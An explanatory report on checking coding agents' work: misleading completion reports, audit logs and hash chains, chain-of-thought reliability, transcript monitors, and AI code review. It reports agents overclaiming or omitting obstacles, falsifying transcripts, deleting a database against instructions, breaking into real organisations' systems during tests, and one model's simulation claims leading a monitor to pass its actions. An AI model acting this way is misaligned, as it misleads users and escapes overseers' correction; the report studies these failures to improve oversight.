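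Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40.28% of their messages in these cases, compared with 17.90% in a random sample from other sessions. Some of that dissatisfaction was surely about the broken software rather than the agent's report.

### What the report leaves out

A report can also mislead by omission. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) says the two new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's alignment tests. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI substantially reduced these omissions by adding instructions to Codex. People who use the models outside Codex may have to write similar instructions themselves.

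In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) is less reassured by the similar scores on the other tests. He expects such tests to become more misleading over time, partly because GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested than its predecessor did. Users may therefore see more omissions than OpenAI measured.

The OverclaimBench benchmark gives a sense of how common omissions can be when a task is tedious. In *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do*, NolanSmyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 leading agents to review collections of code or text files, then compared each final report with the transcript. In two thirds of the runs, the agent never opened some of the files. In about four out of five of those runs, or roughly half of all runs, it didn't tell the user, and it often claimed to have read everything.

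Runs with such misleading reports missed planted defects almost twice as often as runs in which the agent opened every file. An agent that admitted skipping a file would also have missed any defects in it, so the misleading report didn't cause the misses. But with the admission, the user would have known which files still needed to be read.

### When an agent admits failure

An agent's admission that it has not finished may be more reliable than its claim that it has. In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) had coding agents build or improve other AI agents, such as one that translates scientific PDFs. The researchers compared each coding agent's final report with its actions, the code it delivered and the feedback it had received. This evidence contradicted completion claims in 6 of 42 reports on newly built agents and 3 of 19 reports on attempts to improve existing ones. It contradicted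 none of the reports that admitted partial failure.

This pattern makes sense if, as Tang and colleagues suggest, training rewards agents for sounding as if they have finished. An agent that reports a failure despite that training has probably found fairly clear evidence of one. The numbers are small, though, and come from five models, all working in Codex.

The work went worse than the count of nine contradicted reports suggests. The 50 attempts to build a new agent averaged 11.2 points out of 100 on hidden cases. Eleven of them scored at least 90 on the two example cases that the coding agent could see, but averaged 9.9 on the hidden ones. An agent could truthfully report a high score on the visible cases and leave the user with software that hardly works. Comparing a report with the record can reveal a claim that conflicts with what the agent did or saw, but not a failure that the agent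 never encountered.

An agent can also be wrong when it reports bad news. In July 2025, the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin reported that Replit's coding agent had deleted his live database after he told it to make no more changes. The agent reported the deletion but said he couldn't restore the data. Lemkin tried Replit's rollback function anyway, and it worked. If he had believed the agent, he might have given up data he could still recover.

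### Checking reports automatically

Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra to check an agent's report against the record of its work. Its instructions draw on the four kinds of unfaithful claim. The tool picks out the checkable claims, compares each with the record, and gives a verdict with the evidence and a reason.

For comparison, the researchers gave the same model the same reports and records with one plain question: "Can you find any unfaithful claims in the report?" Their published percentages imply these counts:

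| | Unfaithful claims caught, of 484 | Unfaithful claims missed | Faithful claims wrongly flagged, of 1,872 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaithDetector | 421 | 63 | 42 |
| Plain question | 289 | 195 | 78 |

FaithDetector therefore missed about 13% of unfaithful claims, compared with 40% for the plain question, and raised fewer false alarms. Yang and colleagues report a macro-F1 score of 93.06% for FaithDetector and 80.42% for the plain question. An F1 score combines the share of flagged claims that were unfaithful with the share of unfaithful claims that were flagged. Macro-F1 averages this score with the equivalent score for faithful claims.

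In one report, an agent claimed to have built a list with "infinite scroll", which loads more items as the user scrolls down, but the code loaded them only when the user pressed a button. FaithDetector flagged the claim, while asking the plain question did not reveal the error. But FaithDetector also flagged an agent's claim that a standard installation command had created a certain file, because the agent hadn't checked for the file afterwards. The human annotators accepted that claim because the command normally creates the file.

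A one-line question is a weak baseline. The comparison shows that detailed instructions helped, but not whether the four categories were the reason or how FaithDetector compares with a careful person. The annotators and FaithDetector may also have made some of the same mistakes, which would inflate the score.

FaithDetector also relies only on the report and the earlier record. It could easily accept the refund agent's claim that refunds can't exceed the amount paid, because the agent's code and tests both match the agent's reading of the rule. A claim-by-claim check may also miss an obstacle that the report never mentions.

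Developers of AI models could use a detector like this in training, but Yang and colleagues see two risks. First, an agent could learn to avoid false claims by claiming very little. In one session, an agent reported adding a tooltip in seven places when one of the seven had received only the supporting code. Withdrawing the whole claim would remove the error but also hide the work the agent had done. The researchers therefore propose scoring reports separately from the work, and marking down reports that are too cautious as well as those that overstate. Second, an agent trained against an imperfect detector could learn to make false claims that the detector misses.

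## What can logs and traces prove afterwards?

FaithDetector and a person investigating a failure both depend on the run's record. A complete trace that the agent could not alter is strong evidence of what the agent did and in what order. It is much weaker evidence of why the agent did it, even when it includes the agent's written reasoning. Nobody can tell from a trace alone whether the code does what the user wanted. Because developers seldom watch runs live, many will open a trace only after something goes wrong.

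### What an investigator needs

Suppose the shop's accountant discovers the $110 paid out on a $100 order a month after the agent's run. To find out what happened, the developer would need six things from the record:

| Entry | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| The exact request and any standing instructions | Whether the fault came from the instructions or from the agent's reading of them |
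| The versions of the model and the harness | Which other runs might have the same problem |
| Each tool call with its full result | Whether a command ran, and what the agent saw afterwards |
| The files before and after each change | Which faults were there before the agent started |
| Each approval, and whether a person, a rule or a model gave it | Whether anybody had looked at the action |
| A link from each line of code to the run that wrote it | Which of perhaps several hundred traces to open |

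A saved conversation often lacks some of this. Yang and colleagues couldn't classify 56 of the 395 admitted misstatements they collected (14%), because the records didn't show what state the work was in at the time. For example, a transcript might show that an agent restarted a server, but not which version of the code the server then ran.

Products also record the same events under different names. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets common formats for monitoring software, is working on shared names for events in AI systems. Its basic unit is the span, a record of one operation. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* recommends naming the span for a model request after the type of operation and the model. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* covers agents' operations.

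Both documents have the status "Development". The project moved this work to a separate repository in June 2026 and had made no official release there by 21 August (Wang, 2026, *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*). A company that builds its audit records on these names should expect some of them to change. Shared names make records from different products easier to compare, but they don't guarantee that a product has recorded everything an investigator needs.

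### Eight events from the refund run

Here is a shortened trace of the invented refund run, with Claude Code in auto mode. The developer had already written a narrow rule allowing the test command.

| | Event | Content | What allowed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Request | "Let support staff refund part of an order, and make sure that refunds on an order do not exceed what the customer paid." | |
| 2 | Files read | The billing function and its 12 tests | Reading needs no approval |
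| 3 | Edit | The function accepts an amount and refuses one larger than the customer paid | Project edits need no approval |
| 4 | Test run | 11 pass, 1 fails | The developer's rule |
| 5 | Edit | A missing amount now means a full refund | Project edits need no approval |
| 6 | Test run | 12 pass | The developer's rule |
| 7 | New tests | On a $100 order, the code should refuse $101 and accept $60 followed by $50 | Project edits need no approval |
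| 8 | Test run | 14 pass | The developer's rule |

When the accountant reports the loss, people may make various claims about the run. The developer can check some of them against the trace:

| Claim | Evidence in the trace | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All 14 tests passed | Event 8 | Confirmed |
| The developer approved the new tests before they ran | No person approved event 7 | Refuted |
| The agent forgot that an order could have two refunds | Event 7 includes a test with two | Refuted |
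| The test with two refunds expects the right answer | The request doesn't mention this case | Not settled |
| Staff can issue partial refunds from their own screen | No event used that screen | Not settled |

The third row helps explain the failure. The agent had considered repeated refunds and decided that the limit applied to each refund separately, so a reminder to "think about edge cases" would probably not have helped. Without the trace, the developer might reasonably assume that the agent had overlooked repeated refunds.

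An outside investigator with the same eight events would still have to ask the developer what the rule was supposed to mean.

### From a line of code to the run that wrote it

The developer has to find the trace before reading it. Version control can show which change last touched a line. But the usual command for this doesn't show whether a person or an AI made the change, according to *Agent Trace* (2026), an assessment by the software consultancy Thoughtworks.

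Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026) is a proposed format for recording who or what changed code. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, published it in January as a draft for comment. Each record lists files, the ranges of lines that changed, and whether the contributor was a human, an AI, a mixture or unknown. It can also name the model and link to the conversation that produced the code.

Suppose the faulty comparison is now on line 48 of the billing file. The developer would use version control to find the revision that last changed the line, look up the record for that revision, and find the range that includes the line. The record uses the line numbers from that revision, so the developer may have to look for a number other than 48.

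Code also moves between files, so a record can include a content hash, a short value computed from the text of the lines. The same text always gives the same hash, so a tool can recognise lines that have moved. The examples in the specification use a fast hash that isn't designed to resist forgery, so it helps people find code but offers little protection against tampering.

Much of the format is optional. The smallest valid example contains a version, an identifier, a time and a file, and attributes lines 1 to 50 to an AI. It does not name a model or link to a conversation, so a developer who found it would learn little except that AI was involved. Cursor also lets each tool decide where to store the records and how to handle merges and rebases, which combine or rewrite a project's history. Teams routinely do both, and either could easily break the link between a line and the run that produced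 it.

The small open-source tool agentdiff saves a digitally signed record with each change to the project, including the agent, the model, an excerpt of the prompt and the exact lines changed. A valid signature shows that somebody with a particular key signed the record and that nobody has altered it since. It doesn't show that the record was accurate, and the excerpt may omit the sentence that caused a misunderstanding.

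### Keeping the record out of the agent's reach

The harness should keep the log because it carries out the tool calls. If an agent runs two tests and reports that all 14 pass, a log written by the agent could repeat the error. The harness would log the command and its two results.

A log of tool calls can still leave out a lot. For example, an agent may write a script that changes a hundred files and run it with a single command. Cursor suggests saving the state of the files before and after such a script runs and comparing the two.

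A harness should also store its record where the agent can't change it. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that agents in an OpenAI test had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated. A text file on the developer's own machine, such as the one Claude Code saves, is convenient for finding a bug but would be weaker evidence in a dispute, because the developer could edit it, and so could the agent if it had permission.

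Append-only storage helps by accepting new entries but refusing changes to old ones. A chain of hashes lets people check that nobody has got around this restriction. The harness computes each entry's hash from the entry's text and the hash of the entry before it:

hash of event 8 = H(text of event 8, hash of event 7)

H must be a cryptographic hash function, so that nobody can feasibly construct a different text with the same hash. If somebody later edits event 7 so that the test expects a refusal, the hash of event 7 changes, and the saved hash of event 8 no longer matches.

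Somebody who can edit the whole log could change an event and recompute the hashes to hide the change. The harness therefore needs to send the latest hash to a separate system that neither the agent nor the developer controls. An investigator can then recompute the chain and compare its last hash with the copy. This also reveals whether somebody deleted the last few events, if the separate system received a hash after those events.

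Even an intact chain shows only that the entries haven't changed since the harness wrote them. It can't reveal an event that the harness never logged or correct a misleading entry, such as an approval under a person's name that an agent gave through that person's account.

### Recorded actions and stated reasons

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a trace may include this text, often called the chain of thought. It can be useful in an investigation, but it may omit or misstate what influenced the model's behaviour. Anthropic relied too heavily on chain-of-thought text in July 2026 and withdrew part of its conclusion in September.

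On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations during cybersecurity tests. The models' task was to break into a fictional target. They were told that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it open. Anthropic first said that the models appeared to have attacked the real systems because they believed these were part of the simulation.

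Anthropic's longer assessment in September also covered a fourth incident. Anthropic could establish from the transcripts which model had acted, what it did, in what order and for how long (each run involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work). It later corrected two details, including how many outside systems one model had entered. Such questions have definite answers, which investigators can usually find by checking the record again.

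The models' beliefs were much harder to establish. Anthropic acknowledged that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude had written.

The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In its reasoning, the model repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated. Anthropic later showed the results of its tool calls, one at a time, to fresh copies of the same model, which judged that 79% of them probably came from real systems. During the run itself, the model had clearly identified signs of the real internet in its reasoning at only three points, or about 1% of its actions. It could recognise the evidence in isolation, but during the task it nearly always explained it away or didn't mention it.

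Anthropic then replayed parts of the run with edited evidence. At the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to uploading the package, stronger signs of a real system had these effects:

- The share of replays in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%.
- The share in which it took actions outside the test environment stayed at about 45%.

If the model had acted as it did because it believed it was in a simulation, the second figure should have fallen too. But its beliefs did have some effect. When an inserted line stated that the system was on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by the original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated alternative.

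The model's answers also varied with their apparent audience. When Anthropic paused the run and asked about possible harm, 13% of Mythos 5's answers acknowledged it. The share rose to 27% when Anthropic described the answer as a private note.

Claude Opus 4.7's stated reasons fitted its actions better. It wrote that its target was a real company but treated the company as part of the exercise. In replays, a record showing that the business had existed for years made no clear difference to what it did. A notice that access was not permitted reduced the share of replays in which it touched the company's site from about 69% to 23%, and an explicit prohibition from the user reduced it to zero. This is what one would expect if the model was acting on an assumption that it had permission. But the assumption was weak, since every time Anthropic asked who had granted permission, the model conceded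 that its actions weren't authorised.

A single trace is poor evidence of what a model will usually do. In a third case, an internal research model recognised the name of a real company and stopped its attack, which looks like good judgment in the transcript. When Anthropic replayed the run from that point, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time.

Anthropic also looked in the models' internal activity for signs of unstated beliefs. In 234 actions, Mythos 5 explicitly described its environment as simulated. In 44 of these, a tool that translates internal activity into words produced text suggesting that the environment was real. The tool can produce false statements, and Anthropic treats these results as weak evidence.

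It therefore remains a matter of judgment whether Mythos 5 was insincere or had talked itself into a convenient conclusion. Anthropic's researchers sometimes disagreed about such questions. They also used models to classify most of the outputs and couldn't check every classification by hand. METR has agreed to investigate independently. Anthropic was assessing its own models, but its September conclusions were harsher than its July ones, so self-interest probably doesn't explain the change.

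The reliability of written reasoning may also vary between models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company accidentally trained models on their chain of thought in a fraction of its training runs. Anthropic tries to avoid this because it could teach a model to hide its actual reasoning.

These were very long tasks that asked models to attack something, and the models ran without their usual safeguards. Anthropic thinks the same behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. Still, a developer reading a coding agent's trace can apply the same distinction. If the reasoning includes "I have confirmed that the limit covers all refunds on the order", the developer should look for a tool call that tested this claim.

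### Finding the fault in a long trace

A complete record is useful only if somebody can find the important part. The Opus 4.7 transcript that Anthropic studied most closely had more than 2,000 actions. For the first 1,800 or so, the model worked on its intended target, so a reviewer could have read almost 87% of the run without finding the attack, which took up roughly 150 actions. A reviewer who picked 20 actions at random would miss the attack about one time in five. If the sample did include part of the attack, the reviewer would still have to recognise it.

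A search of many transcripts can also fail by leaving out relevant ones. For its July disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 runs in which it believed a model could have reached the internet. It used AI agents to identify those runs, and they missed a set of transcripts. Anthropic found the omission in August while gathering material for METR. The missing set contained the fourth incident, which dated from January. Even a perfect review of the original 141,000 runs would have missed this incident because its transcripts were not among them.

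Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million, and Claude reviewed those. A person spending one minute on each and working 2,000 hours a year would need about 77 years. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity. This is reassuring, but four cases are too few for a good estimate of how many such incidents the method would miss.

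Anthropic also tested whether one of its offline monitors, which review transcripts after the event, would have caught the first three incidents. The monitor is a language model with a second filter. Its results depended heavily on whether it could read the agent's reasoning:

| Incident | With the reasoning | Without the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Flagged about 1% of actions | Flagged about 50% |
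| Internal research model | Caught the incident | Flagged nothing |

In the first case, the monitor classified the actions as harmless because of the agent's claims about a simulation. In the second, it caught the incident only because the agent's reasoning described the harm. Removing the reasoning from every transcript would therefore correct the first error but cause the monitor to miss the second incident. Running the monitor both with and without the reasoning, and examining anything flagged in either run, would have caught both incidents, though probably with more false alarms.

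Somebody also has to act on the flags. Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms, so those environments stayed in use longer. The monitors also may not cover every transcript. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a summary of the company's own report, describes two offline monitors that run over internal traffic at various sampling rates. Before the July incidents, Anthropic generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of its evaluation transcripts. It has since extended its offline monitoring to most other internal use of agents.

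A monitoring alert can come after an attack is already public. During a test in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the attack peaked between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI's internal monitoring tool raised an alert on 19 July, and OpenAI found evidence the next day that its own agents were responsible.

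A company could have complete logs but nobody assigned to read them, and outsiders may not be able to tell whether anyone was monitoring the activity. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic, the Office of Rep. Casar in the US Congress asked whether anyone had collected network logs of the test environments and who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing them. The office also asked again whether anyone had noticed unusual activity, saying that Anthropic's first reply had not addressed the question.

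### What EU law requires

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and monitor how the system operates. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for their own tendency to over-rely on it, override its output and stop it.

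Both articles apply only to high-risk systems. These are mainly AI used for certain listed purposes, such as hiring or credit scoring, and AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products. A coding agent that edits a shop's billing program would not normally qualify. If a company used the same agent to build a hiring system, Article 12 would require the finished system to log its operation, but wouldn't require the company to keep the trace of the agent writing the code.

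The Act originally applied these duties to the listed uses from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing that date to as late as 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Dhanorkar and colleagues argue that governance frameworks like this one assume that human oversight is feasible without specifying what it looks like in practice. A supervisor with a full log and a stop button, as described in the two articles, could still miss 150 harmful actions near the end of a run of 2,000.

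## Which checks from outside the agent add real information?

A complete log shows what an agent did, but someone or something still has to check whether the code is right. An outside check is most useful when it catches faults that the agent's own checks miss, which depends on how many faults it misses and whether the agent misses the same ones. In experiments from 2026, agents from different companies often made the same mistakes, and the best model reviewer was more likely to miss bugs that people had also missed. It still found about 72% of the known bugs in a set of open-source changes, so a second model can be well worth running even if it isn't fully independent.

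### How two checks combine

Suppose one check misses 30% of faults and another misses 20%. Here is what could happen to 100 faults:

| | Misses are independent | Misses overlap completely |
|---|---|---|
| Both checks catch the fault | 56 | 70 |
| Only the weaker check catches it | 14 | 0 |
| Only the stronger check catches it | 24 | 10 |
| Neither catches it | 6 | 20 |

Two checks miss independently if a miss by one makes a miss by the other no more or less likely. If one check misses 30% of errors and the other misses 20%, and their misses are independent, 6% of errors get past both. If their misses overlap completely, the weaker check adds nothing to the stronger one. Adding the stronger check to the weaker one still reduces misses from 30% to 20%, so a second check can help just because it misses fewer errors.

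Two reviewers who never talk to each other can still miss the same faults, because some faults are hard for anyone to find. Suppose half of all faults are easy to find and half are hard, and each reviewer misses 5% of the easy ones and 55% of the hard ones, or 30% overall. If their misses were independent, both reviewers would miss the same 9% of faults. In this example they would both miss about 15%, nearly all of them hard to find.

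### Forty-eight versions of one program

In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested whether programmers who work separately make different mistakes. They had 27 people write the same program, which decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor, and found that the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with 69 combinations of harness, model and programming language. Forty-eight of the programs passed a 200-case screening test and then ran on the same million random inputs.

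Twenty-seven of the 48 programs never failed. If the others had failed independently, at least two would have failed together on about 115 inputs, but this happened on 429.

Most of the faulty programs made the same geometry mistake. They had to find the smallest circle enclosing three points, but many calculated the circle that passes through all three. When the points lie almost in a line, that circle is enormous, while the smallest enclosing circle only has to reach the outer two. The mistake appeared in all three programming languages and in programs from several companies' agents.

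Ron and colleagues also let the programs vote in groups of three. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a trio, so redundancy helped even though the failures weren't independent. Much of the gain probably came from outvoting one program that accounted for more than half of all failures. Voting can't remove a mistake that two of the three programs share, because those two outvote the correct one. The worst trios still failed on 419 inputs.

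### What each check leaves to the person

An outside check compares the agent's code with something else, and a person then has to trust that other thing.

| Check | What it compares the code with | What a person must still verify |
|---|---|---|
| Tests that somebody else wrote or withheld from the agent | Expected answers the agent didn't choose | The answers are right, cover the important cases and demand nothing the request left out |
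| Review by another model | The reviewer's reading of the request and the code | The reviewer has different blind spots, and its complaints are real |
| Comparison with a reference program | The other program's output | The reference is right about the behaviour in question |
| Machine-checked proof | A formal specification | The specification says what the user wants, and the proof's assumptions hold |

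Ron and colleagues' experiment relied on a reference program, which they had checked with 82 tests. A mismatch with the reference didn't always mean that the agent had made a plain error, because some mismatches came from an ambiguity in the specification. Programs could measure an angle in either of two mathematically equivalent ways, but the program's rule for comparing numbers allows a small tolerance, so the two ways give different answers in very close cases.

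A reference works best when the agent is translating or speeding up a program that already does the right thing. In the refund example, a person could check that full refunds still work by comparing the new code's results with those of the shop's old code. The old code never handled partial refunds, so this comparison couldn't show whether to allow a $50 refund after a $60 one.

### Tests from outside can be wrong too

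The hidden tests behind many published results have faults. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* examined SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of 731 public tasks that OpenAI had previously recommended. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. Agents with a human supervisor then judged 200 of these to be broken, while experienced engineers counted 249 broken tasks. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and has withdrawn its recommendation.

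Some of the tests were too strict and rejected working code for not matching details the prompt never mentioned. Others covered so little of the requested feature that incomplete work could pass. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* describes an overly strict test from an older benchmark that required a warning with the exact wording the developers had settled on in a discussion the agent couldn't see.

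The best models passed 80.3% of SWE-Bench Pro. Even if they passed every sound task, they must also have passed about a third of the broken ones, so a pass on this benchmark isn't always evidence of correct work.

The accountant's hidden test in the refund example could fail in the same ways. If it required the exact message "Refund exceeds balance", it would reject correct code that worded the refusal differently. If it tried only one refund, it would accept the faulty code.

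### What maintainers refused after the tests had passed

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) measured how much test results can miss even when they look sound. METR asked four maintainers of three open-source Python projects to review 296 patches by AI agents as they would in real life. The main analysis covered patches that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. METR also included 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted, and didn't tell the maintainers who or what had written each patch.

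The maintainers would have merged roughly a third to a half of the passing AI patches, depending on the model. But they would have merged only 68% of the human patches, even though their own projects had once accepted all of them. METR therefore divides each model's merge rate by 68%, so a model with a 34% merge rate scores 50%. After this adjustment, METR concludes that maintainers would still reject about half of the passing AI patches. The 68% is based on only 47 patches, so the true rate could plausibly be between 54% and 80%.

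Maintainers refused patches mainly because they didn't properly fix the problem, broke other code, or were poor in quality, for example because they were verbose or ignored the project's standards. Better tests could in principle have caught the first two problems, but ordinary tests of behaviour don't measure quality. Later models more often failed only on quality. Maintainers accepted barely more patches from Claude 4 Opus than from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many of the newer model's failures were less serious.

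METR also estimated the length of task that each model can complete half the time, measuring length by how long a person would need. For Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the estimate was about 50 minutes based on the tests and about 8 minutes based on the maintainers' judgments. These estimates are rough because most of the tasks were of similar length.

The agents got one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor would normally revise a patch after review. METR thinks better prompting might solve many of the quality problems, and doesn't conclude that agents are incapable of satisfying maintainers. The newest model in the study dates from September 2025, so current ones may do better. Snorkel AI (2026) found that Claude Opus 5 was well ahead of other recent models at passing tests of behaviour. Those tests don't measure code bloat or departures from a project's usual practices, so we can't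 infer from them how much more of its work maintainers would merge.

### A proof of the wrong rule

Unlike tests, a machine-checked proof isn't limited to a sample of inputs. Nobody has to trust the agent that wrote it, either, because the proof checker confirms each step. But the specification still has to be right.

For an order on which the customer paid P, suppose the program pays out refunds r₁, r₂ and so on up to rₙ. The two readings of the developer's rule become two different formulas:

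- The agent's reading: every single refund rᵢ ≤ P
- The developer's reading: r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ ≤ P

With refunds of $60 and $50 on a $100 order, the first formula holds and the second doesn't. The faulty code satisfies the first formula for all possible refunds, so an agent could prove that it does and truthfully report that the proof checker accepted the proof. An agent that writes its own specification can repeat its misreading there, just as it can in a self-test.

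The person now has to check a one-line formula instead of the whole function, but formulas are easy to misjudge. The expert reviewers in Lahiri's example overrated a weak one. Trying a concrete case, such as $60 followed by $50, is often easier than reading the formula.

A proof also depends on assumptions about everything around the code, for example that refunds on an order happen one at a time.

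### How many bugs do model reviewers find?

*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed measurement. Its benchmark, CRBugBench, has 1,000 code changes from 98 open-source projects, each with a bug that people later confirmed. Half of the bugs were caught by a human reviewer before the change was merged, and the rest were missed and had to be fixed later. A model reviewed each change without being told that it had a bug, and got credit if one of its top five comments identified the bug.

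Claude Opus 5 found 71.9% of the bugs, averaging about $3 and ten minutes per change. Claude Opus 4.6, released five months earlier, found 47.7%.

The errors of people and Opus 5 also partly overlapped. Opus 5 missed 20% of the bugs that people had caught and 36% of those they had missed. Together, people and Opus 5 would have missed about 18% of all the bugs, compared with 14% if their misses had been independent and 28% if they had overlapped completely. These totals would differ in ordinary work, because the researchers chose the sample so that people had caught exactly half of the bugs, but the gap between 20% and 36% doesn't depend on that choice.

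The same models did up to 25.5% worse on 800 changes from two very large code collections at one company. Only 23% of the company's bugs were visible in the diff, compared with 46% in the open-source projects. Finding the rest required knowledge of other files, the project or how the program behaves when it runs. Yet the model reviewers spent only 8% of their turns running code and about three quarters reading and searching.

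The six leading models whose failures the researchers analysed opened the file with the bug in 96% of their reviews, but identified the bug in only 56%. Some reviewers trusted what the code's author had written too much. In a change to Selenium, a tool for controlling web browsers, every model approved a faulty condition because the code comment and the description both stated the intended behaviour. The refund agent's claim that refunds can't exceed the amount paid could mislead a reviewer in the same way.

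Other benchmarks report much lower detection rates. In *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), the strongest reviewers found about a third of the known defects, and Google's commercial Gemini Code Assist found 8.1%. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) reports that several commercial and open-source tools found about 40% of the issues that human reviewers had raised. The benchmarks use different models, bugs and scoring, so a single detection rate for "AI review" wouldn't mean much. Cuadron and Gupta's reviewers, who judged mistakes that agents had already overlooked, were right only 53% of the time.

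### False alarms

CRBugBench doesn't measure false alarms, so a reviewer that flags everything it can within the five-comment limit could score well. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that models often judge correct code as failing its requirements. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), only about 30% of the better reviewers' findings matched a planted error, though some of the others may have been real problems.

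Reported accuracy varies even more for commercial review tools. *Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026) cites a benchmark in which about 49% of CodeRabbit's findings were correct, and Anthropic's report that its engineers marked under 1% of its own tool's findings as incorrect. The two figures aren't comparable, because engineers may ignore a bad comment without marking it.

Osmani also describes an engineer who ran four review tools on 146 pull requests. At 93.4% of the 617 places flagged, only one of the four tools raised an issue. Osmani sees this as strong evidence for combining different tools. However, tools that raise many unrelated false alarms would also flag different places. Researchers need to know which real bugs each tool missed to find out whether the tools have different blind spots.

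### Does the reviewer have to be a different model?

In the survey described earlier, 47% of respondents said their organisations use coding agents to review code that the same agents wrote. Reviewing code with the model that wrote it isn't always worse than using a different model, which can do harm if it is a weaker reviewer.

In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 solve 116 programming problems and then review their own and each other's solutions. The reviewer couldn't run the code and had to return a final program, either unchanged or corrected.

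| Writer | Reviewer | Correct before review | Correct after | Solutions fixed | Solutions broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 26 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 84.5% | 21 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 91.4% | 82.8% | 3 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 3 | 3 |

GPT-5.5 fixed 21 of its 33 failed solutions, so a model doesn't necessarily repeat its mistakes when it reviews its own work. Claude fixed 26 of the 33, but it was also better at these problems, which may explain the difference. When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's work, it sometimes replaced a working solution with a faulty one. A reviewer that only wrote comments would do less damage, if someone checked the comments before acting on them.

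Song's experiment is more favourable to mixing models. It used 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6, with 150 planted errors. Two reviews by Claude in new sessions found 64 errors between them. When Claude and GPT-5.4 did one review each, Claude found 56 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64, for a combined total of 85 different errors. Both missed the other 65, compared with about 54 if their misses had been independent and 86 if they had overlapped completely.

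Much of the improvement may have come from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer. On the items where the comparison was possible, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On the ten programs, however, Claude's reviews scored higher than GPT-5.4's. Song also acknowledges that some records for the same-model reviews can't be checked against the original output.

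CRBugBench is a larger test with newer models. A single GPT-5.6 Sol review had an average detection rate of 57%. Combining three GPT-5.6 Sol reviews raised the rate to 61%, and combining reviews from three different models raised it to 60%. Asking a single reviewer to be more comprehensive raised it to 63%, at about the same cost as an ordinary review. So the fact that reviewers come from different companies is weak evidence that they miss different bugs.

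### Can agents replace human reviewers?

In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) argues that for most changes they already can. He is a software researcher at KTH in Stockholm and co-authored the experiment with 48 programs.

The first is that agents can serve every purpose of code review at lower cost, including finding defects, enforcing standards and spreading knowledge through a team. He notes that human reviewers often miss deep bugs, while agents solve more than 80% of the problems in SWE-bench. But solving a problem is different from judging someone else's solution, and METR's maintainers would have refused many solutions that passed the benchmark. CRBugBench gives better evidence, which partly supports him. Models were better than people at finding severe bugs and reliability problems, and they are improving quickly. But people were better at spotting code that would be hard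 to maintain, and they caught some bugs that even the best model missed.

Monperrus argues that an agent can spread knowledge by explaining a change more fully than a busy colleague would. This is plausible, but people learn from an explanation only if they read it, and having to approve the change gives them a reason to do so.

His second claim is that having people review agents' code is a dead end, because reviewers approve code when it looks right and the tests pass, and the queue grows as agents write more. Much of the evidence supports this. People missed most of the silent defects in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, and human review couldn't keep pace at the company that doubled its output. But an unreliable check can add information. On CRBugBench, combining the bugs people caught with those Opus 5 caught reduced the share missed from 28% to 18%.

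Monperrus proposes that an independent agent review the code and call in a person when the agent is uncertain or the change is risky. This depends on the agents recognising when they are uncertain. The refund agent was not uncertain about its reading of the rule, and a reviewer with the same reading wouldn't be either.

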